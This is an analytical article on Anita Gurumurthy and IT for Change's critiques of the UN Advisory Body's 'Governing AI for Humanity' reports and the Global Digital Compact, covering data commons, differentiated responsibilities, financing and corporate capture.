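# Anita Gurumurthy on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and global AI governance

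## Anita Gurumurthy and the UN proposals she answered, 2023–2024

Anita Gurumurthy is an Indian researcher and advocate who works on the politics of data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence. She is a founding member and the executive director of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bengaluru. In 2024 she and her colleagues sent the United Nations several responses to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of proposals for governing AI across borders. The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, published the proposals in an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024.

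UN member states took up two of the ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted the same month. These became the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). IT for Change and its allies continued to comment as both took shape in 2025 and 2026. Throughout, they have asked whether such arrangements would give developing countries, the Global South, a real say in decisions about AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

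IT for Change, founded in 2000, criticises the usual thinking about technology and development as "techno-utopic" or market-fundamentalist, and often both. It argues that the spread of digital systems has given companies an opportunity to take over social functions, at the expense of democratic participation and gender equality. The organisation has special consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which allows it to attend certain UN meetings and submit statements.

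Gurumurthy approaches AI through the digital economy. Her CV, IT for Change's *Anita Gurumurthy* (2021), lists a project on the regulation of digital platforms in 14 countries, a study for the International Labour Organization of how platform workers organise, and a five-part research project on AI governance and development. In 2019 she published *Platform Planet*, on development in what she calls the intelligence economy, and, with her frequent co-author Nandini Chami, *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance*. In a 2020 policy brief, she and P. J. Singh argued for a law on data commons, meaning data that a community holds and manages jointly. The following year she and Chami proposed a "global digital constitutionalism" as an agenda for the UN's 75th anniversary.

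She had also worked with the UN. In May 2021, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to a group of ten experts to advise on using science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030 (United Nations, 2021). The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, asked her to review a draft of its 2021 *Digital Economy Report*, and she had spoken for civil society at the UN's Internet Governance Forum as early as 2008. IT for Change reports that she more recently sat on the high-level committee of NETmundial+10, a Brazilian-led meeting on internet governance. She was not a member of the Advisory Body.

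### The Advisory Body and whom it heard

Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They worked in government, companies, civil society and universities, but served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas and James Manyika were the co-chairs. Donors paid for the work outside the UN's regular budget. Both reports represent a majority consensus, so individual members did not necessarily agree with every point.

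The Advisory Body worked quickly, spending under two months on the interim report, five months on consultation and under three months on the final report. According to the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it held 18 "deep dives", meetings of specialists on single subjects such as health or education, with more than 500 participants. It also received over 250 written submissions, met governments and other groups at more than 40 events, and drew on surveys of about 350 experts on AI's risks and about 120 on its opportunities. Gurumurthy was invited to two of the deep dives, on gender (7 May 2024) and on data (13 May).

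The consultation was broad, but it leaned towards the richer regions. An annex to the final report lists 47 events in 2024. It puts 15 under Europe, two under Eastern Europe, seven under North America, six under Asia, three under Latin America, and two each under Africa and the Middle East. The other ten are classed as global. A dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, appears under Europe. In the risk survey, half of the 348 respondents were nationals of the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, and 57 per cent lived in the group's countries. This was the result even though the organisers had deliberately sought experts from regions that such discussions tend to miss.

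### From functions to institutions

The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) starts from a "global governance deficit". The Advisory Body's members warned that even AI's benefits might stay within "a club of the rich", and they acknowledged that some AI development relies on cheap and exploitable labour in the Global South. They set out five guiding principles for any new institution. AI governance should include and benefit everyone. It should serve the public interest. It should go together with data governance and the promotion of data commons. It should be universal and multistakeholder, with companies, civil society and experts taking part alongside governments. And it should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals. The members said that self-regulation would not be enough to protect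 the public interest, and that states would have to enforce binding norms.

The interim report's seven institutional functions are jobs that some institution, or a network of them, ought to do. They run in order of "hardness", from gathering knowledge to enforcing rules:

1. regular assessment of where AI is heading, similar to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
2. making different countries' rules compatible, through a framework with UN endorsement;
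3. harmonising technical standards and safety rules;
4. easing the development and use of AI across borders, for example through arrangements on legal liability;
5. cooperation on talent, computing power and data;
6. monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses;
7. compliance and accountability, possibly under binding law.

The Advisory Body estimated that scientific assessment could be in place within 6 to 12 months and enforcement in about 36 months. It left open which institutions should do this work, reasoning that form follows function.

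In its interim report, the Advisory Body undertook to develop the idea of "shared and differentiated responsibilities", with the differences running between companies, governments and international organisations. The phrase is easy to confuse with "common but differentiated responsibilities", the rule from climate agreements that all states share a duty but those that contributed more to the problem, and have more means, owe more. Gurumurthy's allies would later ask for rich states to owe more than poor ones, but nothing in the passage requires this.

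The final report turned functions into seven proposals for institutions and arrangements:

1. A scientific panel of independent volunteer experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter reports in between.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments and other stakeholders together twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare their approaches and share information on serious incidents if they chose to.
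3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems, and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres that offer expertise, computing power and training data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. A global fund would gather money and contributions in kind, from public and private sources, for those who cannot otherwise get computing power, data sets or models.
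6. A data framework would set out common principles and standards for the data that developers use to train AI, and promote arrangements such as data trusts, in which trustees control access on the data owners' behalf.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other initiatives and advise the Secretary-General.

Most of this falls under the less binding functions on the interim report's list. The Advisory Body proposed no institution for compliance, and it kept little of the monitoring function beyond voluntary incident reports and a suggestion that the scientific panel watch for new dangers.

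### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

To show why the UN should be involved, the Advisory Body checked which states were party to seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives. These were the OECD's AI principles and the G20's, both from 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none.

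| UN regional group | States in the group | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 0 |

The figure for countries party to all seven initiatives is weaker than it looks, because one of the seven was a G7 statement. No country outside the G7 could have been party to all of them, so the top group is the G7's membership. The count of 118 countries party to none does not depend on including that statement, but it leaves out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A state can therefore be among the 118 and still have subscribed to international principles on AI. The figures also cover only endorsements, and a government that signed a summit declaration did not necessarily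 have much influence on its wording.

The Advisory Body argued that the exclusion matters because it affects the agenda. The major initiatives gave comparatively little attention to the absent regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data, help with building capacity, and the use of AI in armed conflict. According to the final report, none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country in 2024. The Advisory Body treated this as a rough proxy for AI computing capacity, because most such clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

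### Why there was no AI agency

The terms of reference allowed the Advisory Body to recommend a new international agency for AI and to describe its form and timetable, but it decided against one for the time being. Functions such as verification and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and the consultations had persuaded the Body's members that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with those powers. Member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Body's members also considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, and they chose a small office that would connect other bodies. Some respondents had wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth" instead.

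Doubts also arose about using existing international agencies as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on a bargain in which states accept limits on weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. It covers specific materials, largely under state control, and weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Civil aviation and shipping also have UN agencies, but their civilian and military uses are easy to separate, unlike those of general-purpose AI.

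The members named three developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They conceded that waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late. All three developments concern danger, and none concerns a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Elsewhere in the final report, however, the Advisory Body suggested that states might later want a more permanent institution for sharing AI's benefits.

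### Who wrote the responses

IT for Change attributes only one response from 2024 to Gurumurthy alone, *Gender Critique of UN AI Advisory Body’s Report* (2024), which she submitted for the deep dive on gender. She wrote *Data Considerations for the UN AI Advisory Body’s Report* (2024), for the session on data, with Merrin Muhammed Ashraf, a research associate at IT for Change. That paper is a fair guide to Gurumurthy's views, though there is no way to tell which of the two first had a given idea.

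The fullest of the 2024 texts, the March response to the interim report, has six authors, and IT for Change presents it as the organisation's own. It shows what Gurumurthy was willing to put her organisation's name to, but it is weaker evidence of which points she would have put first. Her essays on the Global Digital Compact are also joint work. Her author page in the online magazine Bot Populi lists two, both written with Chami and one also with Ashraf and Shreeja Sen.

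The submissions of 2025 and 2026 are further removed from Gurumurthy herself. They come from the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition of digital rights networks, feminist groups, trade unions, cooperatives and corporate watchdogs. IT for Change runs its secretariat, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum*. In 2023 the members jointly rejected the "equal footing" version of multistakeholder policymaking, which they said had entrenched corporate power, and defended the legitimate role of governments. Their submission that year followed months of discussion among organisations as different as Oxfam International and the Third World Network. Where IT for Change names the coalition's representatives at UN consultations in 2023 and 2024, it lists Ashraf, Sen, Viraj Desai and Amay Korjan, but not Gurumurthy.

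Not every text issued in the coalition's name had the backing of all its members. Five organisations prepared the Global Digital Justice Forum's answer to a UN survey on the Panel and the Dialogue in February 2025: IT for Change, the Association for Progressive Communications, Global Partners Digital, Derechos Digitales and Media Monitoring Africa. The coalition's submission of May 2026, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is written in the first person plural. The coalition also made a joint statement in 2026 with a second coalition, the Global South Alliance. CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation and member of the Alliance, published it. These texts are reasonable evidence of positions that IT for Change supported, but they cannot establish what Gurumurthy herself would say on points where the members had to compromise.

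## Her objections to the interim report, March to May 2024

In March 2024, IT for Change welcomed the interim report as "an important starting point" for closing a gap in global digital policy, but objected that the Advisory Body had put opportunities and "enablers", such as computing power, data and skills, before risks. Starting with how to enable AI treats its spread as the goal and leaves only the means open to debate. IT for Change wanted people to have a right to debate the design, deployment and purpose of AI. It also wanted an approach to rights that would address historical injustices.

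### Access and capability

In its March response, IT for Change distinguished between having access to AI and being able to make it. It argued that a country is not included merely because its people can use large companies' products, and that each country should have its own computing power, talent and data. The difference matters most when a supplier changes its terms. A health service that rents a diagnostic program may treat patients well with it, but the supplier sets the price, chooses the languages and can withdraw the product. If the health service had its own engineers, records and computers, it could adapt the program or replace it.

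The interim report was closer to this position than the criticism suggests. The Advisory Body wrote that entrepreneurs in regions with little AI capacity "require and deserve the ability to create their own AI solutions", and it called for national investment in talent, data and computing. It also suggested a "distributed-CERN", a network of shared facilities named after the European physics laboratory. IT for Change wanted domestic capability to be the purpose of the whole arrangement, whereas the Advisory Body treated it as one enabler among several.

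In *Thoughts on the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the trade economist Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) called it premature to say that the benefits of AI were going to a handful of states and companies. She argued that perhaps only very large companies or rich governments can pay for the first inventions in a general-purpose technology, but that the gains spread once the technology is part of everyday software. She pointed to early research in which AI helped the least experienced and least skilled workers most. She thought developing countries needed better infrastructure and skills, but that they had needed them before AI.

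Her evidence concerns people who use AI and does not settle who controls the systems or collects the profits. A country can become more productive with imported AI and also more dependent on the exporters. Dependence can also be expensive. In a footnote to the final report, the Advisory Body mentions a company in the Global South that spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model, and says that owning the processors would have cost many times less than renting them. But owned equipment can lie idle and soon goes out of date, and data centres need a reliable electricity supply. A small, poor country may be able to afford only a share in a regional facility.

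### Liability, refusal and "hardness"

IT for Change also wanted companies to be legally liable for the harm they cause. The Advisory Body's members were ambivalent about this in the interim report. They called for binding norms but said only that they "cannot rule out" the need for them at the global level, and they put liability schemes in the slowest group of their timetable. The law professor David Kaye (2024) had similar doubts in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. He noted that the members wanted to avoid gaps in accountability but did not explain which principles should govern duties, liability and reparation. He also found it puzzling that they had not considered competition law as a remedy for concentrated power.

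The demand for a right to reject uses of AI follows from IT for Change's appeal to self-determination. If people may debate a system's purpose, they must be able to conclude that they do not want it. The Advisory Body was worried about the opposite mistake of failing to use AI where it would help, which it called "missed uses". In its example, AI in schools may endanger pupils' privacy, but hundreds of millions of students lack good education. Going without AI therefore also does harm, and governments have to agree on the trade-off.

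IT for Change rejected such trade-offs where rights are at stake, and asked that rights stay non-negotiable in any risk assessment, whatever the outside circumstances. This would stop a government from trading privacy for economic growth, but it helps less when two rights conflict, as privacy and education do in the Advisory Body's example. A right of refusal would also have to specify who holds it, because a government could reject a system that its citizens want, or accept one that a community within its borders has refused.

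IT for Change also asked what the interim report meant by "institutional hardness", the scale on which it arranges its seven functions, since the answer would affect which institutions did what. Kaye independently noticed that the report does not define the term. He took it to run from soft law (advice) to hard law (binding obligation). His reading fits the ends of the scale better than the middle, where cooperation on talent, computing power and data ranks above technical standards, although sharing computers is no more legally binding than following a standard. The ambiguity matters for poor countries because the scale does not show whether rich states would be obliged to share these resources or merely invited to.

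### Common but differentiated responsibilities

To settle who owes what, Gurumurthy and her colleagues turned to the climate rule of common but differentiated responsibilities, which rests on both past contribution and present means. Carried over to AI, it would affect three kinds of obligation:

- **Data sharing.** Countries and companies with the largest holdings would have to open more of their data, while poorer countries could protect theirs until they had industries able to use it.
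- **Intellectual property.** Rich countries would accept looser rules for developing countries, which could then study and adapt protected technology on easier terms.
- **Public finance.** Rich countries would pay more towards computing power and training elsewhere, as an obligation and not as aid.

The argument from ability to pay applies easily to AI, since computing power and company revenues show who has the means. Responsibility for the problem is harder to establish. Past emissions can be counted in tonnes and still warm the planet for everyone, but AI has no equivalent quantity. One candidate is the data that companies have taken from a country without adequate return, which Gurumurthy calls data extractivism. Nobody has kept accounts of it, though, and copying data leaves the original in place. The country lost income and bargaining power that it might have had, and any estimate of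 that loss would be contentious. Another candidate is AI's energy use, but climate agreements already cover the resulting emissions. Accumulated computing power is easier to measure, but it mainly shows who has the means today, so it adds little to the argument from ability to pay. The case for larger obligations on rich states is therefore stronger when based on means and fairness than on past harm.

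Deciding which states belong in which group would be difficult too. The 1992 climate convention listed the developed countries by name, and China was not among them. Yet China came second, after the United States, in the 2023 ranking of national AI capacity that the Advisory Body used. A fixed list for AI would have to either excuse China or abandon the usual division between North and South. Companies complicate this further because a firm may be based in one state, train its models on data from dozens of others and run them in yet another. The principle assigns duties to states, which would still have to pass them on to their companies.

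### Why open data was not enough

The data paper of May 2024 takes up one part of this programme. The Advisory Body had endorsed data commons, which Gurumurthy had advocated for years, but she and Ashraf did not think openness alone would help the Global South. Although anyone may use an open dataset, only organisations with substantial computing power, specialist staff and other data to combine with it can turn it into a leading product, which they can then keep closed. Such a company uses data that a public body paid to collect, pays nothing for it, and extends its lead over local competitors. Gurumurthy and Ashraf saw this as free-riding that strengthens "intellectual monopolies", companies whose power rests on exclusive control of knowledge.

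Their first remedy is conditional access, on terms that differ between users. Those who draw on a common data pool would also have to give something back to it. Some open-source software licences already work this way, requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes on the same terms. A company could easily evade the duty to give back if it could declare everything it had made from the data confidential, so the paper also calls for limits on trade secrets. The communities that the data come from would keep authority over the data and receive part of the gains.

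The model for this benefit-sharing is the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Under the protocol, a company that wants to study a medicinal plant generally needs the consent of the country that provides it, and the two sides agree on how to share the benefits, which may include royalties, joint research or training. Gurumurthy (2025) developed the idea further in *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, which she prepared as a member of that group.

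To illustrate the difference, suppose a health ministry holds two million anonymised chest X-rays with doctors' diagnoses, and a foreign company wants to train a model that detects tuberculosis.

Under open access, the company downloads the images, adds scans from elsewhere, trains its model and owes the ministry nothing. A local start-up can download the same images but cannot afford the computing time. Two years later, the ministry is paying a yearly fee for every clinic that uses the model, and the company treats its corrected diagnoses and test results as trade secrets.

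Under conditions like Gurumurthy and Ashraf's, the company applies for access and states its purpose. The ministry lets a local university use the images freely, but the company must return its corrected diagnoses to the common pool, where the start-up can use them. The company must also disclose which data it used and how accurate the model is for local patients. In exchange for the images, it supplies the model to public clinics at cost and trains some of the ministry's engineers.

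The second arrangement is better for the ministry only if the company agrees to it. The company might use another country's X-rays instead, and its model might work less well for the ministry's patients. Enforcement would also be harder than under the Nagoya Protocol, because a plant sample can travel with papers that show its origin, while the ministry would struggle to prove that a finished model had learned from its images. And the patients, whose bodies the images show, might want different terms from the ones the ministry negotiated.

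Nordås gave economists' reasons for preferring freer data flows. Developers in small markets have little domestic data, so they depend on data from abroad, and conditions on data at every border would hurt them too. She also warned that forcing platforms to share data with start-ups could conflict with privacy and security rules. She thought the World Trade Organization was the best place to set global rules on data flows, though negotiators there had recently dropped the subject from their e-commerce talks. Differentiated terms could answer part of her objection by giving developers from poor countries easier access, but somebody would have to check who qualified.

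Conditions might also discourage the collection of data that poor countries lack. According to the final report, about half of the leading health datasets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, one in Europe and one in Asia. People missing from the data may be unable to benefit from AI. But communities may contribute more willingly when they keep some control. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) examined this tension among researchers who build language software and urged AI producers to give more consideration to the communities whose data they use.

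Governments have had much the same argument about sharing data on disease. According to an account from the University of Ottawa, countries of the Global North, led by the European Union, favoured ample sharing of data on pathogens and outbreaks, which could also help AI research on drugs. Countries of the Global South wanted the resulting technologies, including vaccines, shared with the world in return. IT for Change (2024) sided with the Global South in a paper on "data solidarity", arguing that a vaccine developed from microbial sequences collected in many countries should be a global public good and not just another asset of the drug companies.

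### American objections

While IT for Change was asking for stronger obligations, the United States was arguing against new UN institutions. In written comments on the interim report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, it called new panels, funds and partnerships "premature". It wanted the Advisory Body to establish first what existing agencies could not do. The Food and Agriculture Organization could deal with AI in food security, for example, and the World Meteorological Organization with AI in forecasting. The United States also doubted that a scientific panel on AI could imitate the one on climate change. The climate panel had started from a body of evidence and agreement that AI research lacked, it argued, so an AI panel would reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts".

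Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that Washington had circulated these views to other governments in a confidential paper. His article appeared a week before talks on the Global Digital Compact were due to resume. A month earlier, the Advisory Body had briefed member states on plans that included a scientific panel, yearly meetings on AI governance and a global fund with an initial $10 billion. In contrast to the United States, China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with member states in charge. It also called for "full and equal access" to AI for developing countries. Some civil society groups suspected China and Russia of using the UN talks to extend state control over the internet.

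The warning about duplication had some support inside the UN. Diplomats told Lynch that the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO believed they were already doing what the Secretary-General's technology envoy proposed. But relying on existing agencies would not have met IT for Change's demands, because none of the ones the Americans named could make an AI company share its data or profits. The Chinese position did not meet those demands in full either, because IT for Change had found access insufficient.

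### The demands and the final report

The final report of September 2024 touches on most of the points raised by IT for Change and by Gurumurthy and Ashraf, but it seldom turns them into obligations.

| Demand | Result | What the final report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's own computing power, talent and data | Partly met | A capacity network and a fund for "minimum capacity", but no guaranteed access to advanced computing (paragraphs 146–155, 159, 164) |
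| Larger obligations for rich countries | Partly met | A "duty" to help build capacity, without amounts or enforcement (143, 163) |
| Binding liability | Left out | Criticism of missing remedies, and remedies as a possible task for a future agency (41, 209) |
| A right to reject uses of AI | Left out | Possible global "red lines", but no right of refusal for countries or communities (197, 205) |
| A clear meaning for "hardness" | Partly met | A list of the "harder" functions, which would first need treaties (50) |
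| Conditional access to data | Partly met | Voluntary model contracts and data trusts (170, 177) |
| A duty to give back to common pools | Left out | Encouragement for data commons (168, 177) |
| Limits on trade secrets | Partly met | Support for transparency about training data, but no limit on secrecy (168) |
| Benefit-sharing with communities | Partly met | Compensation for data holders and creators, but no new data rights (138, 175) |

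The "duty" in paragraph 143 comes closest to common but differentiated responsibilities. The Advisory Body based it on what advanced economies can do and did not mention responsibility for past harm. It added that these economies would gain in return, partly through "quality talent and data flows". Gurumurthy and Ashraf, by contrast, thought data flows to rich countries needed conditions.

The red lines also differ from what IT for Change had requested. The Advisory Body called for a clear prohibition on AI that selects and attacks targets by itself, and thought others might become necessary. These would be global bans on a few uses, and would not let a community refuse a lawful system, such as automated welfare decisions, that its neighbours had accepted.

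None of this shows that the submissions changed the text. Paragraph 142 records a complaint that the interim report had not explained how the ways companies obtain, use and conceal training data threaten rights and concentrate economic power. The complaint closely resembles the May paper's argument, but the Advisory Body did not say who had complained. Governments, academics and international organisations had also asked for more on data governance.

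On data, the Advisory Body accepted much of the diagnosis. Its members described a market where the approach is "grab what you can and hide it in opaque algorithms", and they acknowledged that the law makes it hard for people to exercise data rights as a group. But they proposed a framework of principles and model agreements that "need not be binding law", along with marketplaces for anonymised data. Paragraph 175 rules out new data rights under the framework. A community could put its data in a trust and set terms for using it, but the framework would give it no new claim to a share of the proceeds from data a company had already copied.

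## Money and rights in the final report and the Global Digital Compact, from 2024

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The report came too late to shape the negotiations, although the Advisory Body had briefed governments on its plans earlier that year. The "zero draft" of April 2024, the first version that governments discussed, already included an international scientific panel on AI. By the fourth revision, in August, the text also provided for two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to negotiate the panel's rules with governments and consult other groups.

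In the adopted text, states agreed to set up the Panel and start the Dialogue. They also called on standards bodies to cooperate on AI, and asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to form a working group on data governance. On the proposed global fund, they asked the Secretary-General only to develop options for voluntary financing that took the Advisory Body's idea into account. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres was still calling for a fund, with a target of $3 billion, down from the initial $10 billion in the Advisory Body's 2024 plans.

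Gurumurthy seems not to have responded to the final report under her own name. IT for Change's list of her work from May 2024 to early 2025 includes no response. She did write about the Compact, which covered several of the same proposals. In April 2024 she, Chami, Sen and Ashraf assessed the zero draft for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. She and Chami then wrote two essays for Bot Populi, one on the fourth revision, dated 28 August, and another dated 14 October, three weeks after the Compact's adoption.

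The April paper, by four authors, was fairly positive. It called the scientific panel "timely" and welcomed the idea of a UN service to advise governments and companies on human rights and technology. By August, Gurumurthy and Chami thought the negotiators were returning to a failed free-market approach.

### Public and private money

Their first objection was that the Compact relied on private investors to build digital infrastructure in the Global South. The August draft proposed "blended finance" for internet connections, in which public or charitable money covers part of the risk to attract private investment. It relied on companies and philanthropy for AI training and skills. The adopted commitments, as quoted in ITU's *WSIS Process and 2030 Agenda*, still include "innovative and blended financing mechanisms".

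Gurumurthy and Chami argued in October that such finance worsens debt, because private investors lend to developing countries on harsher terms and the projects earn too little to cover the cost. Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 9 per cent to build a data centre. It owes $9 million in interest in the first year. If selling computing time to local universities and firms brings in only $5 million after running costs, the treasury has to pay the other $4 million, probably in dollars. The government could avoid the debt by letting a foreign company build and own the data centre, but the country may then become dependent on that company, which would control prices and access.

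Investors can also weaken local competitors. Gurumurthy and Chami described a Meta translation model that covered 200 languages, 54 of them African. It had many faults in Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi, and the local organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in those languages. Yet Meta's announcement drove investment away from local businesses, according to the essay. The episode is a good example of investors putting a large company's reputation ahead of the quality of its product. It is less relevant to loans for data centres, where lenders look mainly at whether the borrower can repay.

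### What mobile phones show about computing power

The August essay cites mobile internet as evidence that markets do not close such gaps by themselves. In 2023 the mobile operators' association GSMA found that 5 per cent of the world's population had no mobile broadband coverage, while 38 per cent had coverage but did not use it. In Africa, the number of people with coverage who stayed offline rose between 2014 and 2020, even as the networks expanded. Affordability was part of the problem, as more than half of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa had missed a UN target for a gigabyte of data to cost less than 2 per cent of average monthly income.

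These figures are weaker evidence against private investment than they seem. Mobile operators, most of them private, had extended coverage to 95 per cent of the world's population. The number of people who have coverage but stay offline can also rise while access improves. If coverage in a country grows from 10 million people to 20 million, and the share of them who go online grows from 30 to 50 per cent, users rise from 3 million to 10 million, while covered non-users rise from 7 million to 10 million. The essay also offers no comparison with publicly financed networks. The evidence does support the narrower point that building a network does not make it affordable.

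Computing power is a different problem because most of the equipment is missing. Africa has well under 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026). Mobile operators had a reason to build masts in poor countries because millions of customers could each pay a little. A data centre for training AI depends on a few customers who can pay a great deal, and poor countries have few of them. The case for public money is therefore stronger for computing than the mobile figures suggest.

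The point about prices also applies here, since a university may be unable to afford time on processors in its own city. But a data centre, unlike a mast, can be far from its users, so a government could spend the same public money renting capacity abroad. That would be quicker but would leave the government dependent on the supplier.

### Aid, taxes and a CERN for AI

Gurumurthy and Chami wanted much of the public money to come from rich countries' aid budgets. In 2023 the main donors gave 0.37 per cent of their national income, about half the UN target of 0.7 per cent. The October essay treats the target as a minimum and cites activists who regard the unpaid remainder as a debt to the Global South. By the OECD's count, aid fell further in 2024, to 0.33 per cent.

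Two proposed taxes could provide a steadier income than donations because they would depend less on yearly decisions about aid. The Secretary-General has suggested a "digital development tax", which would require international platform companies that have profited from the internet to help pay for connecting everyone else. Civil society groups have proposed a global tax on financial transactions. Either tax would work only if the countries where the companies and banks operate agreed to collect it and give up the revenue. A voluntary fund is easier to start because it does not need this agreement, but donors can more easily decline to contribute.

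To develop AI models, they proposed a publicly funded research institution modelled on CERN, with its own computers. Researchers there would jointly build general-purpose models for the public good, without having to make a profit. Gurumurthy and Chami also expected public funding to widen the range of research. They argued that large companies favour methods that need vast amounts of data and computing power over smaller models and work on health or AI's social effects.

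CERN is a useful precedent for sharing costs, because its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income but each has one vote on its council. The same rule at an AI institution would give poor countries more influence than their contributions could buy, but it would not by itself give them engineers to send there or local services that could run the finished models. The institution would also have to replace its processors every few years to keep up with companies, whereas a particle accelerator can remain useful for decades.

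When aid is falling, the best argument for private money is that there may be no other funding. Participants at ODET's workshops said that partnerships with companies could speed up the creation of datasets and infrastructure that many institutions in developing countries could not otherwise afford. As conditions, they said that the partners should agree at the outset who may use the data and how to share the benefits, and that the project should train local people and leave local institutions in charge.

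Grants also have a drawback, since the projects they fund can be hard to expand. In Malawi, a voice-based emergency service lets people report problems from basic phones, and locally trained speech recognition transcribes their calls. Its organisers still have to turn it from a grant-funded project into a national service. ODET found the same difficulty in every case it examined. Gurumurthy and Chami's demand for public finance is most persuasive for services like this, which need money for decades and have few customers who could repay an investor. A commercial data centre has paying users, so it is better suited to private investment, provided that the government does not guarantee the investors' profits.

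### Rights and the AI supply chain

The August draft's concrete human rights commitments were to protect users from abuse and discrimination. Gurumurthy and Chami thought this far too narrow because it overlooked people harmed by systems they never use. Workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico label data and moderate content for companies such as Meta and OpenAI, often without a guaranteed minimum wage. A company could remove all bias from a recruitment program and still mistreat the workers who labelled its training data. Communities near data centres and chip factories may also have to live with water shortages or hazardous waste.

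Gurumurthy and Chami also wanted the Compact to deal with economic rules. Some digital trade agreements bar governments from demanding to see a program's source code, which makes it harder to investigate a system that affects the public. Patents and trade secrets can keep local firms from building on existing technology. They connected these restrictions to the right to share in the benefits of science, which they wanted the Compact to protect alongside privacy and free expression. The South Centre paper adds a duty for rich states to prevent companies based in their territory from violating rights abroad.

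International law already contains much of this. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects fair working conditions and the right to benefit from scientific progress. But the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, has never ratified it. A sentence in the Compact would not have bound the country either, because the Compact is not a treaty.

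The right to science is also harder to apply than a ban on discrimination. A rejected job applicant can name the employer and ask a court for a remedy, but a country without its own AI industry cannot so easily say which company or state has violated its rights, or how much technology it should receive. In October Gurumurthy and Chami made their demands more specific, arguing that the right to decent work should include transparency about the software that manages workers, and that the right to science should include a share in data commons and the power to examine AI systems. Governments could write both into national law without waiting for a new treaty.

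Other organisations shared part of the criticism. ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, a joint civil society statement, objected that the Compact presents technology as an answer to the climate crisis but ignores the environmental damage that technology causes. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) raises the effect on jobs and the need for a "just transition" for workers who lose out. In *The Global Digital Compact*, Gurumurthy and Chami suggested pursuing a separate programme of action on gender through the coming review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN meetings of 2003 and 2005 that set the terms for internet governance.

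### The risk of corporate capture

Gurumurthy and Chami feared that companies would dominate the new UN bodies. The August draft called for consultations with stakeholders but did not explain who qualified as one, or what governments should do when stakeholders disagreed. Even if the organisers invite both companies and trade unions, they may hear mostly from large companies, which can send specialists to every meeting, while a union in Nairobi may struggle to pay for one flight.

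Their evidence came from earlier forums. After the 2005 summit, the UN set up two working groups on how governments should cooperate on internet policy, and both ended without agreement. The Internet Governance Forum lets everyone talk but cannot make decisions. The August essay also cites research by Mary Ann Manahan and Madhuresh Kumar, who counted more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy since 2000. In Gurumurthy and Chami's view, powerful countries and technology companies had dominated these initiatives. They also cited COVAX, the partnership that bought Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries, as a warning, because it left drug companies' patents intact while vaccines remained scarce.

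These failures do not all have the same cause. Gurumurthy and Chami blamed the United States for the deadlock over internet policy, but a government can block agreement in a purely intergovernmental body too, so rules on representation would not have prevented the deadlock. Such rules would help with the separate problem of companies presenting themselves as just another stakeholder. Gurumurthy and Chami asked for rules that vary with the subject and for a transparent procedure for weighing conflicting interests. They did not specify how many seats a company should have, or whether it should have any when the subject is its own regulation.

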